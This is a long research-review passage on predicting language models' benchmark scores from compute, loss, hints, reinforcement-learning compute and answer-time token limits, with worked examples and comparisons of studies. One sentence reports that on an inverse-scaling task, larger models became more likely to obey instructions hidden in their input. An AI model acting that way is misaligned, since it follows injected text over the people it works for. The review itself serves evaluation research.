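A rival approach skips the loss and fits accuracy to training compute. David Owen had asked how well this works in 2024, in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, and OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval also went straight from compute to success. The most detailed case for it comes from Apple, where Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the law

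−ln(accuracy) = A/C^a,

where A and a are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that chance counted as zero.

This is Hu and colleagues' straight-line formula with compute in place of model size. A two-stage forecast of exact match reduces to the same formula if the loss on the answer falls towards zero as a power law. The forecaster has only two constants to estimate and doesn't need to measure the loss.

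Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the law to runs that used at most 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and was 1.7 on HumanEval.

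They also made two-stage forecasts from their own data, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss. In this comparison the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average. The two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues say that the two-stage curves often fit the smaller models better but extrapolate worse. They attribute this to compounding errors, since the loss-to-accuracy curve amplifies any mistake in the forecast loss. On average, however, their two-stage methods fit the smaller models slightly worse, so some of the extrapolation gap may come from poorly chosen curves. The team also had many training runs, and a developer with only a few might benefit more from the checkpoints that a two-stage forecast can use.

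Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they combined their two steps into a single formula that predicted accuracy from model size and training tokens, its average error was more than 30 points for both target models. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula gave the same accuracy for every model size. But their formula had seven constants, and they could fit it only to the final results of 16 runs. They were also predicting the accuracy of models with 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model, a much longer extrapolation than Apple's. These differences could explain the disagreement, but neither team tested the other's setting.

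The direct law therefore looks better when a developer has many training runs, the small models already score well above chance, and the target is less than about ten times larger. It also suits programming tests, where it is unclear which answer's likelihood to measure. A two-stage forecast is better when there are few runs, or when the loss is still improving on a task that small models barely pass. It can also use models from other families, as Meta did with Llama 2.

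Both approaches depend on the training text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A curve fitted to the other models would have been useless for predicting those scores. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared two series of models with different training text and concluded that a forecast based on compute has to account for the difference. This is a problem for outside evaluators, who rarely know what text a company used.

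Both approaches also tend to treat a test as if all its questions improved together. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) instead groups questions of similar difficulty, fits a separate curve to each group and discards groups that show no regular trend. This can improve forecasts for an ordinary benchmark, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, the discarded questions could include the ones on which models will suddenly improve.

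### Tasks that small models cannot do

Two-stage forecasts still need some successes, because forecasters have to fit the loss-to-accuracy curve to models that can do the task at least some of the time. Krajewski and colleagues had a similar problem with the direct law, and dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their noise disturbed the fit.

Bhagia and colleagues' main forecasts for MMLU used the likelihood of each option's full text. When they asked the models for a letter instead, the ladder models were too small to beat guessing, so the researchers had to fit the loss-to-accuracy curve to checkpoints of the target models themselves. They then predicted final accuracy to within half a point, but needed checkpoints from the first half of one training run and the first quarter of the other. Accuracy had shot up before the checkpoints they used, so this method could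 not have predicted the jump.

Another way around the problem is to make the task easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy rose with model size and with the amount of help the model was given. The hint was either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. A third version mixed the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution.

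They found that extra help raised accuracy in much the same way as extra compute. They therefore fitted one S-shaped formula to both,

accuracy = low + (high − low)/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = p × log10(C) + q × H + r,

where H is the amount of help and the other letters are constants. They added a minimum score for models that are still at the floor. A forecaster can fit the formula to small models, most of whose successes come with hints, and then set H to zero to predict what a large model will do without help.

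They tested this on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of models built for scaling experiments. The smaller models solved almost none of the problems unaided, while the largest, trained with 10^23 operations, solved 25.9%. The researchers fitted their formula to the results of models trained with at most 10^20 operations and helped by the stronger model, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An S-shaped curve fitted only to the unaided scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when they included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

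The result depended on repeated training runs. The average error over forecasts from different sets of small models was 3.3 points with three runs at most of the compute budgets, and 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget. Small models that differ only in their random starting values can therefore give quite different forecasts, even when hints raise their scores above floor level.

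Van Adrichem and colleagues also describe a 2026 forecast by Held, who developed Delphi. All the Delphi models in that fit scored at chance on the test, so Held used models from outside the family to map loss to accuracy, much as Meta had done. Such a forecast is possible only if another developer already has a model that can do the task.

Hints do not require that, but the evaluator does need a correct solution to show the model. For a computer-hacking task, an evaluator could carry out the first few steps of a known attack and let the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this kind of extension but did not test it. Their main results also leave out families in which even the largest model scored zero without help, so those results could reveal few cases where the formula predicts successes that do not occur.

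## Probability on the wrong options in multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, a model passes a question only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one. A forecaster who predicts the correct option's probability exactly can still get the score wrong, because the score also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong options change. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) argues that this is a major reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. In a 2023 paper on emergence, three of the same researchers had found that some jumps in performance disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. The 2024 paper shows that this switch does little to make results on individual questions easier to predict.

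### From the likelihood of an answer to a score

The calculation starts with the answer likelihood, which depends on the total loss over the correct option's tokens:

p(correct) = e^(−loss).

At this point the correct option is competing with every other text the model could write. The evaluator then rescales the options' probabilities, a step called renormalisation:

share(correct) = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the options).

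Accuracy depends only on which option has the largest share. The Brier score uses all the shares:

Σ (y − share)²,

where the sum runs over the options and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

In the invented example below, a larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that a smaller model does, but one wrong option gains even more.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
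|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Its logarithm | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of wrong option B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of wrong options C and D, each | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The answer likelihood doubles, while the share, the Brier score and the result all get worse.

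This can happen because the four options have only 4% of the smaller model's probability and 10% of the larger model's, with the rest on text that isn't among the options. As a model learns what sort of answer fits a question, plausible wrong options can gain probability along with the correct one. Some of the text outside the options may also be correct. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of a single idea between two wordings. If only one is an option, the other takes probability away from it.

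With four options, a model passes if it puts more than 50% of the probability on the correct option and fails if it puts less than 25% there. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided. A model that gives the correct option 40% passes if the other three have 20% each, and fails if one of them has 60%.

### How each step weakens the link with compute

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each step loses. They used five families of openly available models with at most 13 billion parameters (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. For every question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' training compute and their scores, where 1 means that every increase in compute came with a better score.

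On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions in every model family tested. Using the probability instead of its logarithm gives the same result, because it leaves the models in the same order. Renormalising the probability over the answer options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Replacing the renormalised probability with the Brier score made almost no further difference, while replacing it with accuracy lowered the correlations again.

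The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues expected the link with compute to be strongest for the log-likelihood, followed by the raw probability, the share, the Brier score and accuracy. They checked this order for each benchmark and model family, using three kinds of correlation and four ways of summarising the correlations across questions. The order held in at least 82.4% of comparisons for one kind of correlation, and in 85.6% and 90.4% for the other two. The four summaries describe the same set of correlations, so the comparisons overlap a good deal and the percentages are weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests.

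The correlations are rough because each comes from 6 to 13 models or checkpoints. Several use a single model saved at different points in its training, so they show the effect of more training text but not of a bigger model.

Accuracy is also at a disadvantage because it can only be 0 or 1 on each question. Suppose that only the largest of seven models passes a question. Accuracy never falls as size increases, but its rank correlation with size is only 0.61. Some of the drop at the last step therefore comes from the statistic. The larger drop, at renormalisation, does not have this problem because the share and the likelihood are both continuous.

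Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated the correlations from the results for every model, without holding out the largest models and trying to predict them. Their results show where the signal gets weaker, but not how large a forecaster's error would be.

### Why the shifts need not average out

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the wrong options' probabilities do not cancel out, even over a test with thousands of questions, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability and not on the average probability on the wrong options.

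Suppose that on each of two tests, a model gives every correct option a probability of 0.04 and the three wrong options a total of 0.06. On the first test, each wrong option has 0.02, so the model passes every question. On the second, a single wrong option has all 0.06, so the model fails every question. The average probabilities on correct and wrong options are the same for both tests, and adding more questions would not bring the scores together.

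Even random changes in the probabilities on the wrong options can change a model's accuracy. If a model passes 900 of 1,000 questions, and random changes reverse 5% of its passes and 5% of its failures, it loses 45 passes and gains 5, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

Different models often choose the same wrong option. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, examined the wrong answers that a panel of models gave to 369 hard questions. On the median question, 92% of the wrong answers were the same option, compared with about 61% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On 148 of the questions, every wrong answer was the same. The effect may be weaker on easier questions, but on hard ones a convincing wrong option seems to attract many models, so their errors do not cancel out.

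The Brier score does not solve this problem because it is calculated from the shares. Like accuracy, it depends on how the probability is divided among the wrong options. In the example of the two tests, the correct option's share is 40% on both, but the Brier score is 0.48 on the first and 0.72 on the second. The likelihood before renormalisation, which had the clearest trend, cannot be recovered from the Brier score. The score can still turn a sharp jump in a test average into a smooth curve, as the 2023 paper found, but a smooth curve may be just as hard to extrapolate if it depends on the wrong options.

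### Tests on which larger models do worse

If a wrong option gains probability relative to the correct one over a wide range of model sizes, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered a $250,000 prize pool for tasks that showed it. It received more than eighty entries, and its organisers chose eleven tasks on which models of up to 280 billion parameters got worse with size.

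Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original results. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, the score fell and then rose (U-shaped scaling), and on one it rose throughout. On those seven tasks, extending the original downward trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

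Wei and colleagues suggest that such a task contains an easier "distractor task". In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task, which leads them to the wrong option, and large models learn to ignore it. For example, a model that overlooks the word "not" in a question will prefer the answer to the opposite question. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

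The recovery was often incomplete. On several U-shaped tasks the largest PaLM model still scored no better than the smallest, and on the negation task the best model was close to chance. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all four remaining inverse-scaling tasks U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, scores on four tasks rose steadily with model size, and on one logic task models of every size scored almost perfectly.

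*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reported the results of the prize, accepts that many of the trends may reverse, but on one task, which tests whether models obey instructions hidden in their input, performance improved with size at first and then got worse. It also mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 reversed the decline on another of the tasks, though it was unclear whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models. Most of these results are from models that did not reason before answering, so they are a poor guide to how today's models would do on the same tasks. Inverse scaling remains a difficulty for forecasters, and in 2025 Lourie and colleagues named it among the obstacles to predicting task scores.

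U-shaped scaling may also explain some cases of emergence. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models on MMLU, sorting its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and measuring performance by the correct option's share of the probability. On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose with compute. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled among the smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving.

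One of the hard questions asks the model to complete the sentence "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The correct ending is "cold to hot without external energy", but the smaller models gave it only 18% of the probability on average. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the sentence said "does" instead of "doesn't".

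Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They judged a question's difficulty by how well the smaller models did on it, then plotted the performance of those same models. If the smallest models give all four options about the same probability and slightly larger ones have arbitrary preferences, the questions on which those preferences are wrong will be in the hard group and show a dip, and the ones on which they are right will be in the easy group and show a bump. Wu and Lo also found no such pattern on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores rise gradually.

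Another of their checks supports Schaeffer and colleagues more directly. On two of the three tasks they studied most closely, the declines disappeared when they used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share. The correct option had not become less probable as models grew, so its share must have fallen because the wrong options became more probable. But the raw probability, though easier to forecast, was less closely related to accuracy. On the hardest questions it stayed near zero whether a model was guessing or favoring a wrong option.

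### Ways to forecast the score anyway

#### A separate trend for each option

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a trend to the probability of every option of every question, then extending the trends to predict which option would be most probable in a larger model. They found the data somewhat encouraging, since the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left it to future work to test whether such trends extrapolate.

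Even good trends might not show when a model will start to pass. Suppose that a wrong option is three times as probable as the correct one, and that the correct option's probability triples with every tenfold increase in compute. The correct option will catch up after about 40 times as much compute if the wrong option's probability grows by a factor of 1.5 over the same interval, about 500 times as much if it doubles, and about a million times as much if it grows by a factor of 2.5. The correct option's trend is the same in all three cases. A thousand questions with four options each would need four thousand of these trends, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' data each would be fitted to about ten points or fewer.

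#### Grouping questions by difficulty

Wu and Lo used their finding to forecast accuracy. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the point at which scores took off, then averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this predicted the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the overall accuracy did not. However, they had picked the take-off point by hand after seeing the whole curve. When they ended the MMLU data a little earlier, at about 2 × 10^22 operations instead of 3 × 10^22, the main version of the method no longer captured the trend, so the forecast depended on having models very close to the threshold. Some other choices of curve also failed.

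*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, by Chengyin Xu and colleagues at ByteDance, provides a stronger test of grouping. The team had each small model answer every question 100 times and grouped questions whose pass rates rose in a similar way. Grouping matters because a single curve for a mixed test predicts the wrong average. If the losses on two answers are 0.1 and 4, the pass rates are about 90% and 2%, which average 46%. The average loss of 2.05 would imply only 13%.

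Xu and colleagues fitted the groups' curves to eight models with up to 12 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a model with 70 billion, trained with about 27 times the compute. The average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a two-stage forecast from the training loss and 3.1 for a single curve from compute to accuracy. The method also used the scores of Qwen2-72B, an existing model about as strong as the target, to convert results on the predictable questions into results on the whole test. Without Qwen2-72B, the average error was 2.65 points.

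This does not solve the problem of the wrong options. Xu and colleagues left out tests that score a model by comparing the probabilities of the options, because their formula assumes that the loss on the answer determines the pass rate, which is not true of those tests. They also removed questions that every small model failed on all 100 attempts, since the data do not show when a larger model will begin to solve them.

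Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, do include tests scored by option probabilities. They borrow a method from human exams, in which each question has a difficulty and each test-taker has an ability. Here the ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the predicted probability of choosing correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−d(a × log C + b − z))),

where z is the question's difficulty, d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and a and b belong to the model family. They calibrated the method on 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions, after which 50 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate a new model's scaling curve. But the formula has no term for the individual wrong options. With a and d positive, the prediction for every question can only rise with compute, so it cannot reproduce a question on which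 models get worse before they get better.

#### Relying on the average

The most practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that forecasters may not need to predict individual questions. Owen, and separately Gadre and colleagues, found that averages over many tasks were easier to predict than single tasks. Krajewski and colleagues forecast accuracy directly and came fairly close without modeling the wrong options.

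These findings are consistent with the argument about averaging, because shifts among the wrong options can change a test's average without making it jump. As long as their net effect changes gradually with compute, a curve fitted to past accuracy will already include it. The forecast is likely to fail when the effect changes direction, such as when models stop choosing a common distractor. A forecaster interested in one narrow ability also has fewer questions to average over.

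For small models, the wrong options can add noise. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 mixtures of text to test whether small models could reveal which mixture would give the best accuracy at one billion parameters. On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, the raw likelihood of the correct answers in the smaller models was a better guide than accuracy or measures that penalise probability on the wrong options. The total probability of all the options also worked well on these five. This probably means that likelihood reflects how familiar a model is with a subject before the model can tell the options apart. However, the experiment tested rankings of training data, which can be correct even when forecasts of the scores are inaccurate.

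#### Changing the format

Evaluators can also put the options in the prompt and ask for a letter. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that one such format moved nearly all of the models' probability onto the listed options, but accuracy did not always improve. Because the options' probabilities add up to nearly one in this format, renormalising them changes little. The likelihood of the correct letter already depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so the forecaster loses the smoother likelihood that other formats give before renormalisation.

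### Tests without a list of options

When a model writes its own answer, the evaluator has no listed options to renormalise over. If a question has only one acceptable answer and the evaluator samples the model's output at random, the chance of a pass equals the answer likelihood, however the remaining probability is divided among wrong answers.

The probability on wrong options also matters if the evaluator has the model choose the most probable token at each step, a common way to run tests. Suppose the answer is a single token and the correct token has a probability of 0.4. The model always passes if no other token has more than 0.3, and always fails if one has 0.5. The wrong options are now all the other tokens in the vocabulary instead of three known ones, so a forecaster cannot list them in advance.

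Many practical tasks, including those that matter most for dangerous capabilities, have a large number of acceptable answers, most of which nobody has written down. For these tasks, the unknown quantity is the probability of correct answers the evaluator has not thought of, rather than the probability of the wrong options.

One way to avoid both is to measure the pass rate and fit it to compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a separate curve for each k to the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. The curves followed the overall trend reasonably well. A version with model size and training tokens as separate inputs fitted more closely overall, but its error was comparatively large for the checkpoint with the most compute, the one nearest to the models a forecaster wants to predict.

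## How reliably loss tracks task success

Forecasting a task score from loss on general text assumes that models with the same loss are about equally good at the task. Du and colleagues found that this held for models of different sizes trained on the same text. But forecasters often need to predict the score of a model that differs from earlier ones in its training text, design or post-training, and such a model may score very differently at the same loss.

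### A second look at 46 tasks

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. For each task, they looked for a straight-line relationship between the score and a simple function of the loss, such as its exponential. They found one on only 18 tasks (39%). As the loss fell on the other 28, the score got worse (inverse scaling), changed direction (nonmonotonic), was too noisy to give a clear line, showed no trend, or rose suddenly (breakthrough scaling).

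The 39% figure slightly understates how often forecasts can work. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but a two-stage forecast's S-shaped curve can fit it if some of the models have already begun to improve. Still, the full set of 46 tasks is probably a better guide for evaluators of dangerous capabilities than the 17 that Gadre and colleagues kept for their forecasts.

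To compare models trained on different texts, a forecaster has to measure their losses on a common validation text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of this text can reverse the comparison. They compared models trained on C4, which consists of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that includes computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on text in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on the programming text.

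A model trained on C4, a dataset of web pages, does better on a test of everyday English than a RedPajama model with the same loss on code. This is likely because models trained on web pages are bad at predicting code, so a C4 model that matches a RedPajama model on code is probably stronger in other ways.

Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of the DataDecide models, which another laboratory had trained on some of the same texts. Of the ten tasks in both sets, they highlight three whose trends differed. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in the DataDecide results but changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among the DataDecide models, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The laboratories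 had used different model designs and prompts, and one version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options.

One difference came from a mistake in the software that Gadre and colleagues used. An early version had the wrong answers marked as correct for Social IQa, and they ran at least some of their experiments with it. Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

They acknowledge that their data came from only two projects, which may share biases they missed. They also say their conclusion applies to current practice, and that better ways of measuring and fitting could make task scores more predictable. Van Adrichem and colleagues had a similar difficulty when forecasting from hints. Only one of their five model families was explicitly built for scaling experiments, so they could not tell how much error came from the method and how much from inconsistencies within the families.

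### Why models with the same loss can differ in skill

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and only a few of them may be relevant to a given task. In a hypothetical text, one token in a thousand might belong to the answer to a sum.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on all tokens | 2.0000 | 2.0000 |
| Loss on the arithmetic tokens | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss on all other tokens | 2.0015 | 1.9990 |
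| Chance of getting a three-token sum right | 22% | 0.01% |

Model B makes up for its poor arithmetic by being 0.0025 nats better on everything else. A forecaster might easily make an error 20 times as large, 0.05 nats, in a long extrapolation. Models of different sizes trained on the same text tend to improve at arithmetic and everything else together, so their average loss can still be a good guide to their arithmetic. Changing the training text can make average loss a less reliable guide.

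In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Michael Hu, Lourie and others tried to recover some of the information that averaging removes. They built NeuNeu, a small neural network that forecasts a language model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and the probability it gives each of 256,000 tokens of validation text. They trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. They then gave it the first 20% of each new run and had it predict the rest.

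NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The S-shaped curves had an advantage because they used the true loss at each later checkpoint rather than a forecast. Even so, their error on model families outside the data used for the fit was about four times as large as on repeat runs of models in that data.

The token-level losses explain only part of NeuNeu's improvement. A version that used past accuracy and no losses achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and a version that used the average loss did no better. The token-level losses did help noticeably on HellaSwag, where they cut the error from 0.92 points to 0.51. This supports the idea that averaging hides useful information, but most of the gain came from tracking how accuracy changed and from not assuming an S-shaped curve.

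NeuNeu's task is also much easier than predicting a model's performance before anyone trains it, because NeuNeu needs results from the first fifth of the run and so never extrapolates by more than a factor of five in compute. The researchers tested it only on classification tasks, not on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

### Training after pretraining

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect how later training changes a model's abilities. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives rewards for successful attempts.

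Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, further trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Training the models to imitate worked solutions made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks and got worse on most others.

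After reinforcement learning, a model was often more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, however, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one try and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Because the two rates can move in opposite directions, a forecast of first-try success may be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could get out of the model.

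There is also evidence that pretraining loss remains informative after this further training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games, then on worked examples and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Among models that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude. The correlation was strongest among models that had received the most reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

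In these experiments, however, the pretraining text was closely related to the task. Loss on chess games is nearly a task-specific loss for chess puzzles, so the result provides little evidence about loss on general text. Shen and colleagues also made these fits on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and excluded the hardest group because their models rarely solved any of those puzzles. They used the same post-training method throughout, whereas companies change theirs from one model to the next.

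### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

A forecaster can also fit a curve to the reinforcement learning itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used the formula

pass rate = R + (A − R)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a training run, and it closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000.

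This worked only for training methods that stayed stable, and the ceiling depended on the method. In one early experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, a change that a forecast based only on the amount of compute would have missed. The researchers also measured the pass rate on problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is easier to predict than performance on a new kind of task.

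Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on other kinds of tasks. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. As training continued, one run stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

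A factor of two is also a short extrapolation. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the simpler setting of agents that play two video games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for training runs with up to 100 times the compute. The agents' Elo rating, a measure of relative strength also used in chess, was much easier to predict than their average game score. For language models, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to closely predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics.

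*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between the two kinds of training. It collected 682 real training runs and asked forecasters to predict each one from its first 20%. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reinforcement learning reward curves, the scores fell to 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

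### Compute spent at answer time

A finished model's score also depends on how much computation it can use on each task, which evaluators usually limit by setting a maximum number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of raising this limit in *More compute, more capability* (2026). About 8% of the tasks in a set of hacking exercises needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

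The token limit also changed the trend over time. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across the previous year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A forecaster who had fitted the trend to results from the lower limit would have underestimated both the current level and the rate of progress.

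The effect varies widely between tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the usual token limits with much higher ones in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind some of these results.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
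| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath are uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. They let the models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right, which is generous for tasks where a user could not tell which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the evaluator told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Scores also depend on tools and the software around the model. The researchers used a single simple setup, so a better one might score higher.

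AISI lists forecasting high-limit results from cheaper runs as an open question. Researchers have made more progress on a simpler version of the problem, in which a model makes many separate attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves on 10% and 0.1% of attempts. On average, it will solve 33% of the test with 10 attempts per problem and 82% with 1,000. If the second rate were 0.01%, the average would still be 33% with 10 attempts, but only 55% with 1,000. The forecast for many attempts therefore depends mostly on the hardest problems, about which a few attempts reveal almost nothing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) argues more generally that the shape of the average curve depends on how many problems have a success rate close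 to zero.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate that distribution directly. They assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes and failures on each problem. They also run more attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the usual method of extending a straight line on logarithmic axes. However, a beta distribution gives every problem some chance of success, so the method predicts that the model will solve every problem given enough attempts, including problems it cannot solve at all.

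The method also assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true when a model works on one long task and learns from its mistakes. More computation can also lower accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the accuracy of two models on competition mathematics peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models stopped improving as their runs got longer. Making several attempts in parallel gave limited gains, because the models often could not identify the correct one.

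### Checks before trusting a fit

The first check is to plot each model's task score against its loss before fitting a curve. The plot shows whether the score changes direction, whether the losses cover a wide enough range to reveal a trend, and whether any model scores above chance.

A forecaster should test the curve by holding out the largest models, fitting it to the rest and checking how well it predicts the held-out ones. The gap in compute between the two groups should be at least as large as in the real forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* did this for the pass rate of a 12-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of that model's compute, and became unreliable when it included only models below that range. This limit comes from one benchmark and one model family and may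 not hold elsewhere.

Repeating the forecast with a different validation text, prompt format and type of curve is also worthwhile. If the results differ widely, the forecaster should report the whole range. Training the same model several times shows how much of the variation is due to chance. When Khatri and colleagues did three such runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points in either direction.

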